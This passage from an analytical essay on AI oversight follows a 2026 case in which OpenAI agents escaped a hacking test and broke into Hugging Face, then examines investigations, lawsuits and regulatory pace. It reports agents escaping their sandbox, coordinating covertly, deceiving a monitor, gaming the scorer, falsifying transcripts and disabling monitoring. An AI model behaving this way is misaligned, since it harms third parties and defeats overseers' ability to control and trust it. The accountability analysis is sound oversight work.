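METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the terms makes them easier to trust. But companies' right to withdraw silently is a serious weakness. If those with bad results are the most likely to leave, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is, and readers will not know how many reports are missing. A legal duty to take part would solve this and let evaluators publish unwelcome findings without risking their next invitation. It would also require deciding who picks the evaluators, since a government could choose ones it expected to be lenient.

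The case for legally requiring companies to give investigators access is strongest after something has gone wrong, when a company has the most to hide. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff, and search the training data for the source of the behaviour. A full investigation might take weeks or months. OpenAI agreed to let METR examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but METR had no legal right to insist on it.

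## What did each group do when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack, and no human had told them to.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since previous event | Days since attack ended |
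|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 July | Agents escape from OpenAI's test and attack Hugging Face | – | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI was behind it | 3 | 3 |
| 19 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 3 | 6 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits that its agents were responsible | 2 | 8 |
| 29 July | Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research make their first visit to OpenAI | 8 | 16 |
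| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports | 28 | 44 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 35 | 79 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 47 | 126 |

The public heard about the attack three days after it ended and learned who was responsible five days after that. The lawsuit came 18 weeks after the attack ended. But some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before 8 July.

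### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted security staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. They traced the scanning to ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the attack, and found that agents were passing messages through an internal server. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

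On 4 July the agents' activity brought that server down, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator powers over it. This time OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day. The three warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the agents first took confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, on 11 July.

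OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. Some of their colleagues had known about such message boards for weeks. This is the problem of many hands within a single company, since those who had noticed something odd could not have called off the tests themselves. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

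OpenAI had also removed safeguards that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. One of these safeguards is a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Turning off a model's refusals makes sense in a test of its hacking ability, but OpenAI could have used a monitor that alerts staff when an agent leaves the test without spoiling the result.

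The Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release did not help, because OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the hacking. On 21 July, after the attack was over, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls.

### How Hugging Face stopped the attack

Hugging Face found the intruders with its own AI-assisted monitoring and cut off their access on 13 July. Several of its security tools had picked up signs of the attack earlier, but nobody put them together in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the technology company noze's summary of Hugging Face's later report.

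Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible. The company had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

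On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's network. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

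Neither company knew everything that had happened until they compared records. Landau's argument for overlap depends on this kind of comparison. OpenAI might well have traced the attack by itself, because the alert came from its own network and the stolen credentials pointed to Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack, so OpenAI would have found it hard to keep its role secret for long.

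Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with specialist staff, good records and the computing power to run its own large model. Australia's government, by contrast, took about three months to learn of the Medicare intrusion.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could and could not do.

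They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. To check whether these were complete without relying on OpenAI's word, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' main message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

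OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. It was a fair question, because the test's creators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

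OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They needed the models because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data at one point and often accepted an agent's own view of its conduct. When one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly describe this as deceptive. Wijk and colleagues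 could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

Whatever made the model misbehave in the test could also have distorted its reading of the evidence. Some of the evidence was also false, because about 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of their transcripts, apparently as experiments. It would have helped to have a model from another developer analyze the evidence too, and OpenAI could have kept the records private by running a downloadable one on its own computers, as Hugging Face did.

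Concern for METR's relationships with AI companies affected the text, as it did in METR's earlier risk report. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

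The terms did not stop the investigators from correcting OpenAI. The company had announced in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents, around 60 were mainly trying to do this, while roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and the researchers had no time to check it carefully. An agent that tries to fool its scorer is a worse sign for safety than one that looks up the answers.

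### What the press added

Reporters pressed OpenAI to explain the attack, though they had not discovered it. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table, saying the company was still investigating. The next day, as executives at other AI companies demanded more details, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had said on 21 July that it would share more when its investigation was complete, so the pressure may have affected the timing or detail of the report more than the decision to publish it.

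In the press, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's detailed reconstruction with OpenAI's brief update. After the August reports, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's report contained no code and that the company had still not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a question about the prompt. METR's investigators had described the instructions in general terms, including a rule that agents must use only the intended flaw, but outsiders could not check the wording.

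Some coverage highlighted facts that OpenAI had published but not emphasised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, which take up a few paragraphs of OpenAI's 37-page report. KQED looked at how the incident fell outside the narrow reporting duty in California's AI law.

Most of this reporting depended on what the two companies chose to release. *The New York Times*' September report about dismissed safety warnings was an important exception. METR's investigators could not have checked its claims, because OpenAI's own decisions were outside the scope of their investigation.

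### The states step in

State attorneys general acted on their own initiative. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's admission, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). A letter like this has little force by itself, but a subpoena is a legal order to hand over information. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced one on 24 August. California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

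California sued both OpenAI's business and the non-profit that controls it. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than modern AI.

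Other allegations concern the investigation itself. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

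OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

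The claim that the attack was foreseeable has the most public evidence, since OpenAI's own report describes the earlier alerts. The court must decide whether this amounts to breaking the law. Outsiders cannot yet judge the dispute over cooperation, because they haven't seen what OpenAI sent. The count of 80 incidents is weak evidence of severity, because some may have been trivial, and a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not.

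OpenAI's reply relies partly on the outside investigation, but its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the main question in California's lawsuit, which is whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards. A company can truthfully say that it let independent researchers in even if they were not allowed to examine the conduct in dispute.

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), about the value of the free model credits METR's investigators used. The total could be far larger if the court counted another way, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the disputed practices. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

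The lawsuit may discourage other developers from being open. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that some agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and other developers may conclude that publishing such incidents helps prosecutors. A law requiring every developer to disclose them would weaken that incentive to stay silent, because an honest company would no longer stand out.

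### Which checks could have stopped the attack?

| Check | Did it need OpenAI's consent? | Could it have stopped the attack under way? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring and security staff | They were part of OpenAI | Yes, by ending the test |
| Hugging Face's security team | No | Yes, but only on Hugging Face's own systems |
| METR and Redwood Research | Yes, for access, scope and publication | No; they arrived 16 days after it ended |
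| The press | No, though the companies supplied most of the evidence | No; it learned of the attack afterwards |
| State attorneys general | No | No; they also learned of it afterwards |

Hugging Face's security team was the only check independent of OpenAI that was fast enough to affect the attack while it was happening. The team was defending its own property and did not know that OpenAI was involved. It had no power over the agents once they were off its systems. Six days after Hugging Face shut them out, agents were still breaking further into OpenAI's own network.

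Hugging Face exposed the attack, outside investigators then explained the agents' behaviour, reporters pointed out what was missing, and California asked a court to impose consequences. This took four months, and OpenAI made some of the most important corrections before any public body compelled it to. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July and all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Hugging Face's disclosure and the embarrassment that followed probably encouraged OpenAI to act quickly, but OpenAI also had good reason to protect its own network.

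Compulsory investigations would not need OpenAI's consent, but they would still begin after the damage was done. Only OpenAI could have ended the whole operation, and its monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July went off because agents had started attacking OpenAI's own systems. If they had instead attacked only a target with weaker security than Hugging Face, the attack could have gone on for much longer before anyone noticed.

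## Can the checks keep pace with AI development?

California sued OpenAI 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, which is quick for a government. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol, the successor to one of the two models involved. This is a small example of the pacing problem, in which a technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, who helped to popularise the term, attributed the problem to lawmakers writing laws as if technology stood still, and to legislatures, regulators and courts becoming slower at revising them.

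A government that acts early may act on the wrong problem. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. Once the effects are clear, so many businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

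Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, and preferred choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. Supporters of iterative deployment can use part of this argument, since an early release produces knowledge that no forecast could. But each release also increases dependence on the technology, which makes later changes harder. A developer that releases a model to learn from its mistakes therefore has to learn quickly and be able to withdraw the model.

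### The arithmetic of delay

Adding overseers shortens the time it takes to find a fault, but not the time it takes to correct it once found. Suppose four overseers work independently and each would take 12 months on average to find a fault. If their chance of finding it in the next month stays the same however long they have already looked (an exponential waiting time), each finds it at a rate of 1/12 per month. Together their rate is 4/12 per month, so the first discovery takes 3 months on average.

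After that, someone has to investigate (2 months in this example), take legal action (6 months) and get the company to put things right (12 months). The total is

3 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 23 months

| Watchers | First discovery | Later steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| Four | 3 months | 20 months | 23 months |
| Eight | 1.5 months | 20 months | 21.5 months |
| Four, with later steps twice as fast | 3 months | 10 months | 13 months |

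Going from four watchers to eight saves six weeks, while halving the time the later steps take saves ten months. These figures are invented, and they apply to a company that resists. A willing company can skip most of the later steps, as Meta did when it deleted its rules on chatbots flirting with children before Reuters had published them. The example also assumes that the watchers are independent. If all four are waiting for the company's next safety report, they will be no faster than one.

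### How fast is AI changing?

Leading developers now release new models every few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At that rate, the 23 months in the example would cover about nine releases.

Release dates don't show how much better each model is. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes tasks that take a human expert two hours about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that such a model can't necessarily do everything a professional does in two hours. Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically, and real work is messier.

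The growth rate depends on the start date used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, and the last column applies each to the 23-month example.

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth over 23 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 12 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 40 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 230 times |

Independent checks support the trend better than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally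 hard for AI. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve, because moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Organizations that measure AI capabilities also have trouble keeping pace. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and at one point in 2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated Opus 4.6's at around 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

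*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

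Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A rule based on the March results would have been out of date within eight months.

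OpenAI also tracks real work by its own researchers. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But progress was uneven, and agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

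### How fast do lawmakers move?

| Law | Proposed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months, then 12 more before the Commission could enforce them |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

California looks fastest partly because its lawmakers had already done much of the work on a stricter bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced that bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California took nearly 23 months, counting from the introduction of SB 1047.

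AI can change while a law is still being negotiated, as happened with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules in the middle of negotiations.

Still, legislators don't have to pass a new law for every model, so comparing these times with METR's doubling times overstates how far the law lags. A duty to report serious incidents applies just as well to next year's models, and California's suit against OpenAI rests on laws much older than the company. Specific provisions, such as a threshold based on the computing used in training, do go out of date. Broad wording lasts longer, but it leaves more to argue about in court, which also takes time.

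### Models that never leave the company

Release used to be a reasonable time to start checking a model, because few people could use it before then. Now a developer may use a model internally for months to write code and run experiments before releasing it, or may never release it, as with the prototype that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face. Users and reporters cannot normally see such a model, American state officials get only periodic summaries of its risks, and the EU's rules may not apply to it.

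This hidden use grew quickly in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked before June. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

Some of the dependence that Collingridge worried about is already visible at OpenAI. Several teams there used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. If a safety problem forced OpenAI to switch its agents off, its researchers might have to relearn how to help one another.

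People who see only released models may also misjudge how fast AI is improving. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise steady pace, but the unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

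Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a way to speed up AI research would make it harder for the checks to keep pace. But the redactions also prevent legislators from checking the finding on acceleration, which matters most to their timetable.

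METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two.

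The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to how much AI speeds up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even with exceptional access, METR did not publish this warning until 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing, and by then Anthropic had newer models.

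### The case that institutions have time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world at roughly the speed of electricity or the internet. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important. They distinguish inventing better models from building useful products, and both from the much slower process of changing how people and organisations work. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them. Hospitals, banks and airlines have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, including existing regulation.

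If this is right, a model's test scores can double several times while its effects on most people change only a little. Institutions would have years to notice problems and adapt, and they would learn more from watching how people use AI than from guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over drastic restrictions on who can build AI.

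Some of the 2026 evidence supports their view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that on 1 September the best model could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam puts that at 133 times the real figure at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure at Google (about 9 minutes). The gap is still very large, at 33 and 41 times, when the comparison uses the same models.

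These numbers are compatible with OpenAI's 46%. An agent can finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks and still fail one in five 12-minute tasks. A business that needs reliable work will keep people checking such an agent, which slows adoption, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Naam acknowledges the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some tasks in the internal data may be impossible. Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

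But slow adoption protects people only from harms that arise through adoption. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for the agents to break into its servers. Unreliability is also less of a safeguard here than it is in business, because an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. (A defender of the normal-technology view could fairly answer that Hugging Face caught the intruders with AI-assisted monitoring, which is the kind of resilience the essay recommends.)

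AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and by October the figure was $2,400. This increase did not require rebuilding the workplace, as adopting a new technology in a factory can. The slow spread of AI through hospitals and banks is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will spread through the few companies where it could speed up AI development.

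### The case that institutions will fall further behind

The opposing argument is that AI could speed up its own development. If AI makes researchers faster, they produce better models, which make them faster again. Legislatures and courts get no comparable boost, so they fall further behind. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help.

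If AI progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, as METR estimates, a response that takes 23 months has to deal with what would once have been 46 months' worth of progress. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, it has to deal with about 32 months' worth. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz, using what he calls a naive extrapolation, says full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

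People inside the companies share some of this concern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI concedes in its September report that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. If he is right, a law that takes 22 months, as one in New York did, would be too slow even if its contents were perfect.

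The same September report contains reasons for doubt. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. Limited computing power may also hold research back. METR's finding that AI could not design a useful test supports these doubts, because judging which experiments are worth running is a large part of research.

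Neither view is fully convincing as a forecast. A doubled pace at one company, on tasks with clear answers, is well short of a runaway process, but it is also hard to reconcile with AI progress staying gradual enough for institutions to adapt at their usual speed. The existing delay is a problem on either view. Even if METR's slowest trend had continued, models would handle tasks 12 times as long at the end of a 23-month response as at the start. The argument over automated research is mainly about whether institutions can ever catch up.

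### Which harms can wait?

The delay matters more when the harm can't be undone, even if the developer can fix the product. For example, a company can correct a chatbot that encouraged a user's suicide, but it can't reverse the death.

A slow check is still worth having when the harm can be put right afterwards, although more people are harmed in the meantime. Suppose a faulty system wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people a month. If it is corrected after 23 months, it will have wrongly refused 23,000 people, compared with 32,000 if there had been only one watcher. The lender can still reopen their applications and pay compensation. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism and the case for iterative deployment seem most reasonable for harms of this kind.

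For irreversible harms, what counts is whether the correction arrives before the accident. Suppose that a hidden fault causes a disaster after 60 months on average, again with an exponential waiting time. The chance that the disaster comes first, if the correction takes *t* months, is

1 − e^(−*t*/60)

That is about 41% with one watcher and 32% with four. If somebody could order a halt as soon as the first of the four watchers found the fault, after 3 months, it would be about 5%. Extra watchers help much more when one of them can reach a person with the power to stop the system at once. (This treats the average delays as fixed, which is accurate enough for a comparison.)

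The irreversible harms that worry people most include the theft of a powerful model, the spread of a disease made with AI's help, and the escape of agents from their developer's control. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining measures that apply before harm occurs with existing remedies that apply afterwards. Only the measures that apply beforehand are much use against irreversible harms. Theft and escape can happen before a model is released, so these measures would have to apply before a company starts using the model widely inside its own operations, as one bill in Congress proposes.

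For now, the developer is usually the only one who can stop work at that stage. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the system its models trained in after finding that agents had compromised its research computers. It then paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by another 59%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction may well have made Astra safer, but it gave anyone outside OpenAI little extra time.

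## What happens when one side gains power over the others?

Distributed oversight depends on each group being able to resist the others. When California sued OpenAI, for example, the company had no power to dismiss the attorney general or cut the state's budget. A check stops working if the group it restrains can choose its overseers, control what they know or punish them for objecting. Both AI companies and governments have used such powers since 2025.

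### Capture without bribery

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get regulation that benefits them. A rule worth millions to a few companies may cost each member of the public almost nothing, so the companies have far more reason to lobby. Stigler gave the example of railways, which supported state limits on truck weights because trucks were taking their business.

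For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts how AI companies might capture policymakers. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews can't show how often these methods work. Most of the methods are legal. An official who relies on a company's briefings and might like a job there can come to share the company's view of the risks without doing anything corrupt. Publishers paid by companies and non-profits funded by donors can similarly come to share their funders' views.

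Regulatory capture is easier to allege than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still helps the public, but less than it should. The cuts to the maximum fines in California and New York look like weak capture at worst, because the laws still give officials information they didn't have before.

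### AI money in the 2026 elections

Companies can also try to influence who writes the rules. In the United States they often do this through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Main known backers | Aim | Money, as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | One light national framework instead of separate state laws | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own account |
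| Meta's committees | Meta | State politicians friendly to the AI industry | About $65 million committed |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | Candidates who favour AI safeguards | $20 million from Anthropic, towards a goal of $50–75 million |

Even at the top of its range, Public First Action would have well under half as much money as the other two combined. Leading the Future's first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future reported $125 million, while the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million.

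This money may change few votes in general elections. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments for *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on voters' choices was zero. Campaigns had more effect in primaries, where voters cannot use party to choose between candidates. The money may also work by frightening legislators. In 2024 a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and Andreessen Horowitz spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, who lost. Even if the advertisements did not decide that race, other politicians may prefer to avoid such a fight.

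Public First Action gives candidates another source of support, which is countervailing power in Galbraith's sense. But its largest known donor is also a frontier developer, so both sides of the argument depend partly on companies the laws would regulate.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. A party to a lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from outsiders. One of the non-profits, Encode, was campaigning for SB 53 at the time. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August with a subpoena that covered his private messages with California legislators. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the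 company's restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding OpenAI's critics and whether they were working with Musk. He described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

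OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about money, because Musk owns a rival developer and had an obvious interest in blocking the restructuring. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a non-profit's correspondence about a safety bill for a dispute with Musk. A judge can narrow an excessive subpoena, but can't undo the damage if employees become less willing to confide in a small watchdog after learning that OpenAI tried to obtain its messages.

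### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can do far more to a critic than a company can. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce the limits technically. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

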